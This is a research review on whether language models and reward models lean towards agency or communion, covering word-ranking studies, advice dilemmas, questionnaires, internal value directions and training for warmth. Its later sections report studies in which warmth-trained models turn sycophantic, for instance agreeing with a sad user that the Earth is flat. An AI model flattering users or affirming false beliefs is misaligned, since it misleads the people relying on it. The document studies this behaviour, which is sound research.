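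Murthy and colleagues conclude that the base model "may have an outsized impact" compared with the data or the algorithm. They are right to be cautious, because they base this on eight training curves and not a formal test. Alibaba and Meta had already given both models instruction tuning and preference training, so the study can't show that the difference comes from pretraining. It does show that differences between base models can affect which remark an assistant chooses.

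The direction of the difference is harder to reconcile with the one-word results, in which reward models built on Qwen favoured communion words even more than those built on Gemma. Here, Qwen gives less weight to kindness than Llama does. Both results could be right, because the politeness model defines kindness as making someone believe that their cake was better than it was. That is closer to flattery than to friendship, and honesty is one of Trapnell and Paulhus's communal values. Being informative isn't especially agentic either. Murthy and colleagues link Qwen's emphasis on information to its strength in mathematics and reasoning, which has no obvious bearing on how a model ranks "love".

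### Advice on real dilemmas

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, found what looks more like a leaning towards agency. They used 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit forums for advice (about careers, about friendship, from men and from women). Each dilemma has two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option (here, fulfilment and stability), and the researchers grouped the 2,288 values into four broad ones. These match the four ends of Schwartz's axes fairly well. For example, "exploration and growth" corresponds to openness to change, and "benevolence and connection" to self-transcendence.

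GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose an option for each dilemma. For every pair of values, the researchers calculated how often a model chose one over the other, and they averaged each value's three results to get its winning rate:

$$R_i = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(R_{ij} + R_{ik} + R_{il})$$

Every win for one value is a loss for another, so the four win rates must average 50%. The rates below follow from this average and the differences the researchers report.

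| Value | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploration and growth | 55% | 56% | 58% |
| Achievement and impact | 51% | 55% | 53% |
| Security and stability | 51% | 48% | 52% |
| Benevolence and connection | 43% | 41% | 38% |

Benevolence and connection came last in all three models, significantly below each of the other values (p < .001). Growth and achievement did not differ significantly from each other. The gap between growth and connection was widest in the friendship forum, at roughly 33 to 35 percentage points, compared with 7 to 13 in the forum for advice from women. Careless measurement is unlikely to explain these results, because two of the researchers checked 800 of GPT-4o's labels and accepted 92% of them, and about 92.5% of the models' choices stayed the same when the options switched places.

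In the one-word rankings, by contrast, most of the reward models, including most of those built on Llama, put a form of "love" first. But a model can rank love above freedom and still advise someone to leave an unhappy relationship without contradicting itself. People who ask strangers whether to end a friendship probably have a reason to consider it. The communal option in such a dilemma is often to stay loyal to a particular person, and advising against that may reflect concern for the person asking.

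Chen and colleagues also did not compare the models' choices with human advice on the same dilemmas, so we can't tell whether connection's 43% win rate is lower or higher than it would be in a sensible friend's advice. Their method assigns each option one dominant value, which fits some decisions badly. Moving abroad to join a partner, for example, could count as either growth or connection.

### Tone and recommendation

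The models in the Reddit study could reply only "Option 1" or "Option 2", so their answers were no longer than those to the greatest-thing question. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) examined free-text answers. The researchers generated more than 300,000 requests in which two values conflict, such as one for a thrilling story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson, and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Claude 4 Opus then identified the values that each model expressed more distinctively than the others did, and the researchers sorted these into 26 categories.

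Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stood out for emotional depth, the Claude models for ethical responsibility, and OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok 4 for efficiency. Emotional depth sounds communal and efficiency sounds agentic, so this is some evidence that developers' models differ along similar lines in longer text. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller relative of Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose connection least often in the Reddit study. The two measures can differ because a warm answer can still recommend putting other things ahead of connection, such as a job in another city.

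Google makes both Gemini and Gemma, but the study can't show whether Gemini's emotional depth is connected to Gemma's leaning towards communion. It included only one Gemini model and could not separate the effects of pretraining from those of everything Google did afterwards. The judge was also one of the twelve models. Zhang and colleagues found no clear separation between developers on some values that bear on agency and communion, including "personal growth and wellbeing".

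### Questionnaires and ordinary replies

Another approach is to give language models the questionnaires that psychologists give people. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, tested whether models' answers match what they are likely to write. They gave eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families two questionnaires about Schwartz's ten values. They also calculated the log probability that each model assigned to prewritten replies to realistic messages.

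The replies come from *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a dataset built from 104 real messages, including requests to chatbots and letters to an advice column. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each message. A total of 681 people, about 46 per reply, rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts and completed a values questionnaire. For example, a reply was labelled "benevolence" if people who valued benevolence tended to identify with it. Unlike the entries in the word lists, these labels depend on who identifies with a reply, not on anyone's opinion of what it means.

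Song and colleagues ranked the ten values for each model by both methods. The two questionnaires agreed well, with an average rank correlation of 0.74, but their correlations with the reply probabilities were only 0.31 and 0.28. A model's questionnaire answers evidently do not predict well which ready-made replies it gives a high probability.

One reason may be that models can recognise what questionnaire items measure. When the researchers asked models whether an item measured a given value, their average scores were 0.68 and 0.71 out of 1 on the questionnaires, but they scored only 0.10 on the realistic replies. A model that recognises a question about benevolence can give the answer its training has made most acceptable. The two kinds of measurement also differed when the researchers told models to answer as someone over 80. The models' questionnaire scores shifted much as real older people's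 scores differ from other people's, but their reply probabilities did not shift in this way.

The reply probabilities appear to support the one-word rankings for agency and communion, but differences in reply length could explain the result. Replies labelled with benevolence had the highest average log probability in seven of the eight models and the second highest in the other. These scores are totals over all the tokens in a reply, so longer replies usually score lower. In Qwen2.5 72B, benevolence scored −161.8 and achievement −196.0. If each token has a log probability of −2 on average, the whole gap would disappear if the achievement replies were about 17 tokens shorter. All eight models also scored the same replies, so a few short or conventional ones could have raised benevolence's average in all of them.

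The value labels also explained only about 4% of the variation in the reply scores, the same as random labels would. For the longer questionnaire, they explained 53%, compared with 23% for random labels. Song and colleagues conclude that the stable values other researchers have reported may not exist. The evidence doesn't require this conclusion, because a label based on who agrees with a reply can be a weak measure of what the reply expresses. Their description suggests that they counted strong negative correlations as well as positive ones. If so, some replies that benevolent people rejected would count towards benevolence, which would blur any real pattern.

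Han and colleagues instead asked 44 models to rate how similar each of these replies was to the model's "own thoughts". Most models rated benevolence, security and self-direction highly, and power, achievement and tradition low. Among the agentic values, independence therefore ranked near the top and status near the bottom, which fits a high rank for "freedom" without any general preference for agency. But these ratings are still self-reports, so the models may again be giving the most acceptable answer.

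### How stable are the answers?

Two studies may disagree about the same models only because they present their questions differently. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 opinion questions to five leading models, including Llama 3.1 405B. They changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries in human surveys.

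They also had models compare job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in contrasting styles. One contrast, individualist against collectivist, is fairly close to agency and communion. The model's preference changed significantly depending on whether it judged as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and this role had about four times the effect of the number of points on the rating scale. Asking for reasons first had no statistically significant effect on this contrast, but it had a large effect on others, such as long-term against short-term orientation.

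An earlier study had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they gave the model a four-point scale with no neutral option, but on a five-point scale it chose "No preference" in every comparison. The model may still have an underlying preference, since developers train assistants to avoid offensive answers and neutrality is the safest answer to such a question. The result shows that a forced choice can reveal a preference that the model would not otherwise express. Neither the Reddit study nor a ranking of single words offers a neutral option.

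Some measurements are less fragile. The difference between Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models persisted across 54 wordings of much the same question, and the order of the options made little difference in the Reddit study. But Khan and colleagues found some of their largest effects when they changed the format or the role. Token scores also leave no room for reasoning, and in the politeness study, commercial models with a small reasoning budget projected a more informative balance than those with none, by about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

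### What could explain the disagreements?

The studies differ in at least four ways, any of which could produce conflicting results. First, they measure different constructs. Softening a verdict on a cake, staying loyal to a friend and ranking "love" highly are all communal, but a model that does one may not do the others. Second, they test different models, and a result for GPT-4o is weak evidence about Llama. Third, they examine different stages of training, from pretrained models to finished assistants. Fourth, they use different response formats, from one token to a full reply. It is also unclear whether models' own text falls into the dimensions of agency and communion at all.

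One inexpensive experiment would test the format while keeping the models the same. Researchers could write two replies to each of the Reddit dilemmas, equal in length and quality, with one recommending the more agentic option and the other the more communal one. The ten reward models from the one-word study would then score both. Let *a*<sub>L</sub> be the share of dilemmas in which the Llama-based models score the agentic reply higher, and *a*<sub>G</sub> the same share for the Gemma-based models. The quantity of interest is

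$$D = a_{\text{L}} - a_{\text{G}}$$

Using shares avoids comparing raw scores between models. If *D* is clearly positive, the leaning extends from single words to advice. If *D* is close to zero, the leaning may be limited to one-word answers, at least for these reward models.

Separating all four explanations would take a larger study. Researchers would test Gemma, Llama and Qwen at each stage from pretrained model to finished assistant, using the same training data and methods wherever they do the training themselves. They would present the same conflicts to each version as single words, as choices with and without a neutral option, and as full replies. They would test independence, status, affection and honesty separately.

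| Explanation | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Different constructs | Within one model and format, a preference for independence does not predict one for status, or affection does not predict honesty |
| Different models | The families differ in the same direction at every stage and in every format |
| Different training stages | A gap between pretrained versions shrinks or reverses in the finished assistants |
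| Different formats | The same version of a model leans one way in single words and another in choices or full replies |

More than one of these could be true, so the design has to vary them together. A sample of people should also answer the same dilemmas. Without their answers, the experiment could show which model gives the most weight to connection, but not whether any model gives it less weight than people do.

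## Are these the right two dimensions for language models?

Psychologists developed agency and communion to describe people, who have to pursue their own goals and live in groups. A language model does neither, so models might differ from one another mainly in other ways. Some researchers therefore derive dimensions from what models write or from their internal activity. The dimensions they find vary with the method and only partly match agency and communion.

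### The case for borrowing

Psychologists had tested agency and communion long before anyone applied them to reward models. The word lists match people's ratings of professions fairly well, so a high rank for communion words has a meaning that doesn't depend on any language model. The labels are also easier to understand than a direction computed from a model's internal activity, which is a list of numbers that someone has to interpret. Most people already know roughly what it means to put friends before success.

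Borrowed dimensions also let researchers compare models with people. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) makes this comparison with Schwartz's ten values. Several language models label each question in the World Values Survey with the values it concerns, and a majority vote settles disagreements. Each person's answers become numbers, from 1 for "very important" to 0 for "not at all important", and their score for a value is the average over all the questions about it. Nobody has survey data like this for a dimension found only in language models.

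The contrast between "Freedom" and "Love" also supports borrowing the two dimensions, because Christian and colleagues found it by searching the two models' whole shared vocabulary, without using the word lists. But the same search also found a theme that agency and communion don't cover. Besides "Knowledge", Llama's most distinctive tokens included "Discovery", "Cur" and "Wis", the last two probably the beginnings of "Curiosity" and "Wisdom". Their scores were far below that of "Freedom", but someone who had never heard of Bakan might still have described the difference between the models as freedom and knowledge against love and hope.

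### Asking models for their values

In *Beyond Human Norms*, Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to derive dimensions from the models themselves. They argue that human value systems may not suit models because human and model cognition differ so much. Their method, ValueLex, adapts the dictionary studies of personality research. They created 525 "respondents" from more than 30 language models by varying settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. Each respondent completed sentences such as "If my responses are based on certain values, the terms are as follows".

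The respondents produced 43,884 words, which the researchers reduced to 197 distinct value terms. Factor analysis found terms that tended to occur together, a clustering algorithm grouped them by similarity of meaning, and GPT-4 named the groups. There were three:

- **Competence:** accuracy, efficiency, knowledge, helpfulness
- **Character:** empathy, kindness, friendliness, altruism, freedom
- **Integrity:** fairness, transparency, accountability, confidentiality

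The system that Biedma and colleagues call "non-human" closely resembles the competence, sociability and morality that Leach, Ellemers and Barreto proposed for judgements of human groups. Competence is also a common name for the agentic dimension. The system conflicts most clearly with the word lists over "freedom", which it groups with altruism and patriotism. The Spanish students who rated nouns also grouped freedom with benevolence, so this doesn't seem peculiar to language models.

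Many of the terms, such as "helpful", "factual" and "unbiased", are words that developers use to describe a good assistant. A model asked for its values may be repeating them. The results for purely pretrained models support this explanation. These models produced 564 distinct words, although their total output was only about a quarter as large. One early Llama model listed "Family, Cherish, Happiness, Work, Money, Health, Faith, Religion, Friends", while the instruction-tuned Tulu 2 listed "Confidentiality, Competence, Integrity, Objectivity, Respect". The words from pretrained models formed four dimensions that resembled the four ends of Schwartz's axes.

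Human dimensions may therefore suit pretrained models better than finished assistants. *RoleConflictBench* (2025), which applies Schwartz's values to the reasons models give when social roles conflict, also finds that training narrows the range of values in those reasons. Larger and more heavily tuned models mostly appealed to benevolence, security and universalism, and no model appealed to power, stimulation or hedonism. The three values they favored are all on the communal side of Schwartz's circle. If finished assistants nearly all give communal reasons, those reasons can't reveal much about how they differ in agency. This problem affects Christian and colleagues' results less than it would affect a study of assistants alone, because they found their difference in pretrained models too.

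Biedma and colleagues also had models complete 50 sentence beginnings, such as "My greatest worry is", and used GPT-4 to rate how well the completions fitted each dimension. Pretrained models scored close to neutral, but their completions are often off topic. One continued the word "I" with a question about upgrading computer memory, which is neutral about every value. A model can get a neutral rating this way and still rank "freedom" higher than another model does, so these scores need not contradict the difference between pretrained Gemma and Llama.

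Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* that asking models for value words invites biased answers, so they used AI systems to identify the values expressed in models' free text. They measured 33 instruction-tuned models, each under 21 prompts that steered it towards particular values, and found five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Social responsibility sounds like communion and self-competence sounds like agency, but risk-taking and rule-following are closer to Schwartz's contrast between openness and conservation.

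Ye and colleagues report that their five factors describe models better than Schwartz's values do and better predict which models are safe. But they used the same measuring tool to construct and test the factors, which probably gave their system an advantage. A bigger problem is that much of the variation may come from the instructions in the 21 prompts, so the factors could describe how models act when told to hold certain values rather than how they differ without those instructions.

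### Directions inside Olmo and Llama

A model's internal representations might be organised differently from its answers. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (July 2026) examines these representations in Olmo 3, whose training data and intermediate versions are public, and in a Llama model with eight billion parameters. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, is a shorter version of the work on Olmo.

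The study started from 3,307 values, such as "helpfulness" and "professionalism", that *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) had extracted from real conversations with Claude and grouped into 265 broader ones. The researchers combined these 265 with requests that Zhang and colleagues had written to bring two values into conflict. Each of the 43,960 requests comes with 14 sample responses by Claude 4 Opus, seven for each value, ranging from strongly opposed to strongly in favour.

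The researchers used Olmo's and Llama's internal activity on these samples to compute a vector for each value. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. If λ<sub>k</sub> is the variance along the *k*th direction, the first two directions together cover

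$$\text{share of variance} = \frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \lambda_3 + \cdots}$$

If the share were near 1, two numbers per value would describe the vectors almost completely. In both models, one direction in the plane of the first two components ran from "safe" to "non-safe" values, and a perpendicular direction ran from emotions to logic. Safe values included "trauma responsiveness" and "age & developmental appropriateness", and non-safe ones included "luxury", "goal orientation" and "sexual freedom & pleasure".

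The two directions partly overlap with agency and communion but are not the same. Emotions are closer to communion than logic is. "Goal orientation" is agentic and counts as non-safe, while "trauma responsiveness" is communal and counts as safe. A cautious model could therefore seem to lean towards communion, at least in tests with risky requests.

### The effect of refusals

The direction from safe to non-safe may describe a habit of refusing more than a value. Each value has a refusal score, the share of its most favourable sample responses that decline the request. "Intellectual property rights" has a high score because refusing is often the response that best respects them. A model that refuses often will rank such values highly, whatever its reason for refusing.

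Among the twelve models Zhang and colleagues tested, refusal scores correlated strongly with many of the value rankings. The correlation was positive for the Claude models and negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. This also weakens the evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro stands out for emotional depth, since a model that refuses to write a story has little chance to show any.

To reduce the problem, the researchers generated new requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would answer, with sample responses that contained no refusals. The first two components then accounted for a smaller share of the variance, so refusals had produced part, but not all, of the apparent structure. Models' rankings in the new test still correlated with the original refusal scores, perhaps because a model that expresses one cautious value tends to express others.

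Training also moved many values together. Safety-related values rose when Olmo learned from example responses and fell during direct preference optimisation. Sun and colleagues used the training data alone to predict which values would rise or fall during preference optimisation, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. They found that most of the change came from Olmo refusing less often. The direction clearly helps predict behaviour, but a willingness to refuse would explain much of its success.

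These dimensions also depend more on outside assumptions than they seem to. The list of values came from Claude's conversations, and Claude wrote the sample responses. A list based on another model or on a human dictionary might have produced different directions in the same Olmo model.

Describing a language model by a ranking of values also assumes that the ranking is fairly stable. Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* by fitting a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each value a single score, to 90% of the conflicts between values and predicting the rest. The predictions were 88.1% accurate for Grok 4 but only 62.4% accurate for OpenAI's o4-mini (guessing would give 50%). Since a separate score for every value doesn't describe o4-mini's choices well, a small set of dimensions probably won't either.

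### When the largest dimension is a way of answering

Questionnaires have a similar problem to refusals. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 language models 45 questionnaires designed for people, covering personality, values, wellbeing and other subjects. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and ran a principal component analysis on the scores. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%.

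The first component did not correspond to any single trait the questionnaires were designed to measure. Models at one end agreed more with statements about feelings and bodily sensations, while models at the other end agreed more with statements that make a person look good. When Plisiecki and colleagues told the models to answer as a typical human, disagreement between models fell most on the items that correlated most strongly with this component. Human ratings of the items, including how much each concerned inner life and how desirable it sounded, explained 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items correlated with the component, so this interpretation is only partial.

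The component did not sort models neatly by developer either. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54, in a range of about −10 to 8 across all 50 models. The largest difference between models may therefore come from how developers train them to talk about themselves. This is a problem for borrowed questionnaires, which no longer measure what they measure in people. It is equally a problem for derived dimensions, because the statistical methods used to find them do not distinguish a habit of answering from a difference in values.

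### Warmth and competence inside a model

A model can also represent a human dimension without preferring either end of it. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) looked for warmth and competence, the dimensions of the stereotype content model, inside two Llama models and OLMo 2. They first had each model write messages from imaginary users with certain traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". They used 131 warmth traits and 104 competence traits, singly and in pairs, which produced 274,830 messages per model.

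They then trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to predict from a model's internal activity which traits lay behind a message. The best probes were right about 80% to 90% of the time for warmth and 75% to 85% for competence. When the models were asked for their impression of the user, their accuracy was close to chance, because they tended to answer "warm" and "competent" regardless of the message.

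Deas and McKeown also applied the probes to 2,000 opening messages from real conversations. In all three models, messages with higher warmth and competence scores got replies that a much larger Llama model rated as better. The coefficient for warmth in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.49, so the odds of a higher rating were about 1.6 times as high (*e*^0.49) at a warmth probability of 1 as at 0. Competence also predicted hedging. In the same model, the expected number of hedging terms was about 69% lower at a competence probability of 1 than at 0.

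The impression of the user may not have caused the better replies. The analysis controlled for message and reply length, but a competent message is probably also clearer and easier to answer.

It also doesn't show that the models value warmth or competence. A model has to represent warmth to write either a kind character or a cruel one. The probes also gave lower scores, especially for competence, to texts in African American dialect than to matching texts in mainstream English. The models had evidently learned a stereotype, which they can do without valuing what it describes.

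A reward model makes the difference between representing and valuing easy to state. Its scoring layer multiplies the internal state *h* by a set of weights *w* to get the score. Suppose that *p* is a direction in which *h* moves when a response becomes warmer. Moving a distance *t* along it changes the score by

$$\Delta r = t\,(w \cdot p)$$

A successful probe shows that *p* exists, but whether the model rewards warmth depends on *w* · *p*, which can be positive, negative or zero. Unlike the probes, the rankings of "love" and "friends" are evidence about *w* · *p*. Deas and McKeown's probes also concern the person who wrote a message, not the response that a model should give.

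### What the two approaches can settle

The derived dimensions differ enough that we can't treat any of them as the models' own value system:

| Study | What the researchers analysed | Main dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biedma and colleagues | Value words from more than 30 models | Competence, character, integrity |
| Biedma and colleagues | Value words from pretrained models only | Four, similar to the ends of Schwartz's axes |
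| Ye and colleagues | Free text from 33 models under 21 prompts | Social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence, rationality |
| *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* | Internal activity of Olmo and Llama | Safe or non-safe, emotions or logic |
| Plisiecki and colleagues | Answers of 50 models to 45 questionnaires | One large component, related to inner experience and social desirability |

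Dimensions borrowed from psychology, such as agency and communion, can show whether models differ in something people already care about, even if the models differ more in other ways. Two models may differ most in how they format text, but someone choosing between them may still want to know which one ranks "friendship" higher. But these dimensions can't reveal a difference that psychologists never listed, and they can combine things that models treat separately, such as independence and power.

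Derived dimensions can reveal such differences, as the prominence of refusals shows. But a dimension can explain a large share of the variance without being important, or even being about value. People still have to choose the material, name the resulting dimensions and decide whether they matter.

Some methods combine the two approaches. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) has people and models sort the same 140 statements by priority. The sorts of 35 people formed three groups, which the researchers labelled "empathic protection", "civic decency" and "liberty and accountability". The researchers then compare models with people using priorities found in the people's own answers, without assuming agency and communion in advance. But only five people defined the third group, so another sample could easily produce different groups.

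Training offers a more direct way to find out which values belong together. In *May Research Note: Mapping the Space of LLM Values*, the researchers trained copies of a model to prioritise one of nine values each, then measured how often each copy prioritised the other eight. If the original model prioritises value *j* at a rate *a*<sub>0j</sub>, and the copy trained on value *i* does so at a rate *a*<sub>ij</sub>, the effect is

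$$M_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij} - a_{0j}}{1 - a_{0j}}$$

A rise from 40% to 70% gives 0.5, or half of the largest possible increase. If agency is a real dimension in a model, training the model to prioritise achievement should also make it prioritise independence more, with much less effect on care. That would be better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers would have caused the change.

### How to test the two-dimensional account

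Christian and colleagues call for a broad survey of base models and for work on further dimensions of value. Both are necessary because they compared only three model families, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and so could not have shown that two dimensions are too few. Three points always lie on a plane, so if each family has one score for agency, one for communion and one for each of a hundred other categories, the first two will normally predict all the others perfectly, even if every number is random.

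A proper test would score many base models on many categories, including knowledge, beauty, fairness, tradition and pleasure. Researchers would then predict each model's score in every other category from its agency and communion scores, and calculate the share of variance explained. With *N* models and random data, two predictors explain on average

$$\text{share expected by chance} = \frac{2}{N-1}$$

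This is 100% for three models, 22% for ten, and about 7% for thirty. The models would also have to be reasonably independent, and Llama 3.2 3B is not independent of the larger models it learned from.

The survey should ask about both the best and the worst thing, and use words that are equally pleasant and equally common. Researchers should also score independence, achievement and power separately. If models that rank "freedom" highly don't also tend to rank "status" highly, agency is not a single dimension along which models differ, even if it works as one for people.

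It isn't obvious how much variance two dimensions should explain. Deas and McKeown cite research in which warmth and competence accounted for 54% to 63% of the variance in the stereotypes that language models generate. The dimensions were designed to describe people, as those stereotypes do, so they may well fit differences between models less closely. A fairer standard is the share explained by the first two principal components of the same data, which is the most that any two dimensions can explain. If agency and communion explained 50% and the first two components 60%, there would be little reason to replace them. If agency and communion explained 10%, they could still identify a real difference between Gemma and Llama, but they would not describe well how language models' preferences differ in general.

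## What follows for building and choosing models?

Christian and colleagues conclude from the difference between Gemma and Llama that choosing a base model is partly a choice of values, and that alignment work (making AI systems act as people intend) should begin in pretraining. These conclusions matter to users only if the difference affects the finished assistant. The researchers measured reward scores and log probabilities but did not train an assistant with any of the reward models.

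### From reward score to assistant

A leaning has to survive several steps between pretraining and the advice a user gets, and researchers have tested only the early ones:

| Step | Evidence that the leaning carries over |
| --- | --- |
| Pretrained model to instruction-tuned model | Measured in one small Gemma and one small Llama |
| Instruction-tuned model to reward model | Measured in controlled training runs |
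| Scores for single words to scores for full replies | Mostly assumed |
| Reward model's scores to the assistant's replies | Assumed from the mathematics of reinforcement learning |
| Assistant's choice of words to its recommendations | Assumed |

Christian and colleagues write that the bias shows in "downstream LLM behavior", but their evidence is the ten highest-scoring tokens of each reward model. The inference is reasonable, but an assistant helping with a tax form never has to choose between "love" and "freedom", and the reward for its reply will depend mostly on other things.

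The penalty for drifting from the starting point complicates the fourth step. For any two answers to the same question, the constant in the formula for the ideal trained model cancels out, which leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{freedom})}{\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{love})} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{freedom})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{love})} + \beta\,(r_{\text{freedom}} - r_{\text{love}})$$

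The first term on the right comes from the assistant's own base model and the second from the reward model. Suppose that these are the only two answers, that a Gemma-based assistant starts out four times as likely to answer "love", and that a Llama-based one starts out four times as likely to answer "freedom". Suppose also that a Llama-based reward model scores "freedom" 0.69 higher than "love", and a Gemma-based one scores it 0.69 lower. The trained assistants would then answer "freedom" this often:

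| Assistant starts from | Reward model starts from | β = 1 | β = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | Gemma | 11% | 2% |
| Gemma | Llama | 33% | 80% |
| Llama | Gemma | 67% | 20% |
| Llama | Llama | 89% | 98% |

A low β means a strong penalty, so the assistant's starting point determines which answer is more common, while at a high β the reward model does. A stronger penalty therefore limits the influence of the reward model's leaning only by preserving the assistant's. Christian and colleagues make a similar point about a 2025 study by Xiao and others, which found that the penalty can carry a bias from the starting model into the trained one. Correcting for that effect would still leave any bias in the reward model. If a developer uses the same model family for the assistant and the reward model, the two leanings add together.

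Training the four combinations in the table with real models would test this directly, but no one appears to have published such an experiment. The politeness study by Murthy and colleagues comes closest, but it used only one reward model, so it can support only the first term of the formula.

### What the choice of base model decides

The evidence supports a weaker claim than Christian and colleagues' conclusion that choosing a base model is "as much a consideration of values as of performance". The difference in values is medium-sized and was found in rankings of single words, while Malik and colleagues found a clear difference in mathematics between base models on full replies. Developers therefore have a clear reason to prefer one base model over another for grading mathematics, but only weak evidence, from 2024 models, to guide the choice for a communal assistant.

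The advice to begin in pretraining applies mainly to the few companies that pretrain large models. Most developers who build on an open model can't change its pretraining, but they can test several base models before choosing one. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work by Korbak and others, who got better results by pretraining models in line with human preferences than by adjusting them afterwards. Tice and colleagues also made harmful choices rarer by adding text to pretraining. Both groups knew which direction was an improvement, but it isn't obvious that a developer should want more agency or more communion.

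### The cost of training for warmth

Psychologists have long warned that people who lack agency can have too much communion, a pattern called unmitigated communion. The nearest experiment on language models is about warmth of style. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions with verifiable answers.

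The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase across models and tasks was 7.43 points, and it depended on what else the user wrote:

| User's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
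| --- | --- |
| Question alone | 7.43 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a wrong belief | 11 |
| Question with a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The third row shows increased sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In one example, a user felt down and thought the Earth was flat. The warm model sympathized and agreed, while the original model corrected the mistake. The abstract gives a larger range of 10 to 30 points, which probably describes the conditions with the largest effects, because the average for plain questions is well below it.

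Ibrahim and colleagues also tested other explanations. Warm models gave shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only to 6.99 points. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style had error rates between 13 points lower and 3 points higher than the originals. Asking for warmth in a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, had a weaker and less consistent effect than training.

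The first version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), had a more definite title and tested the cold style on only two models. The "can" in the later title is wise, because results from a retest have since cast doubt on the explanation.

### Was warmth the cause?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added a comparison that the original study lacked. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same public source, once with warm rewrites and once with the replies unchanged. If warmth causes the errors, the unchanged replies should do little harm. Averaging their results on misconceptions, trivia and medicine gives these accuracies:

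| Model (8 billion parameters) | Before training | Unchanged replies | Warm replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.3% | 62.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3 | 67.3% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3% | 54.3% | 58.0% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points with unchanged replies and 5.9 points with warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between long casual conversations and short factual questions, and this explanation fits the results for these models.

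It does not easily explain why cold replies did so little harm in the earlier study. Model size may be part of the reason, since Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions only of much larger models, and their own 8-billion-parameter model was the one that lost general knowledge. The test format may also matter, since Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for misconceptions and medicine, where a warm manner has less room to affect the answer than in a written reply to a sad user. Training a large model on warm, cold and unchanged replies, then testing its written answers, would help test both explanations.

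The retest provides little evidence about sycophancy. Before any training, the three models gave the non-sycophantic answer only 4% to 6% of the time on the test Shi and colleagues used, so they had little room to get worse.

Another of their experiments does suggest that uniform warmth has a drawback. They wrote two sets of replies to the same 4,803 prompts, one warm throughout and the other direct about mathematics, firm with users who invited flattery, professional about medicine and warm only in emotional support. On a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the uniformly warm versions scored lower by 15 points for Llama, 29 for Qwen and 7 for DeepSeek. But when tone was matched to task, Llama's score for writing code fell from 43% to 32%.

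Removing warmth also causes problems. *FIGS* (2026) reports that a system prompt demanding factual accuracy made every model tested less sycophantic, but also made models more likely to fail to acknowledge users' feelings when they should have. About half of these new failures were severe. Even a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth increased such failures in two of four assistants.

Users' ratings also suggest that a developer gains little trust by making a model more than moderately warm. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) used prompts to set Gemini 2.0's warmth and competence at three levels each, and 58 people, most of them young adults, rated the conversations. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.6 for warmth. Warmth mainly made the chatbot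 seem more human, and going from medium to maximal warmth had no clear effect on trust or on how human the chatbot seemed.

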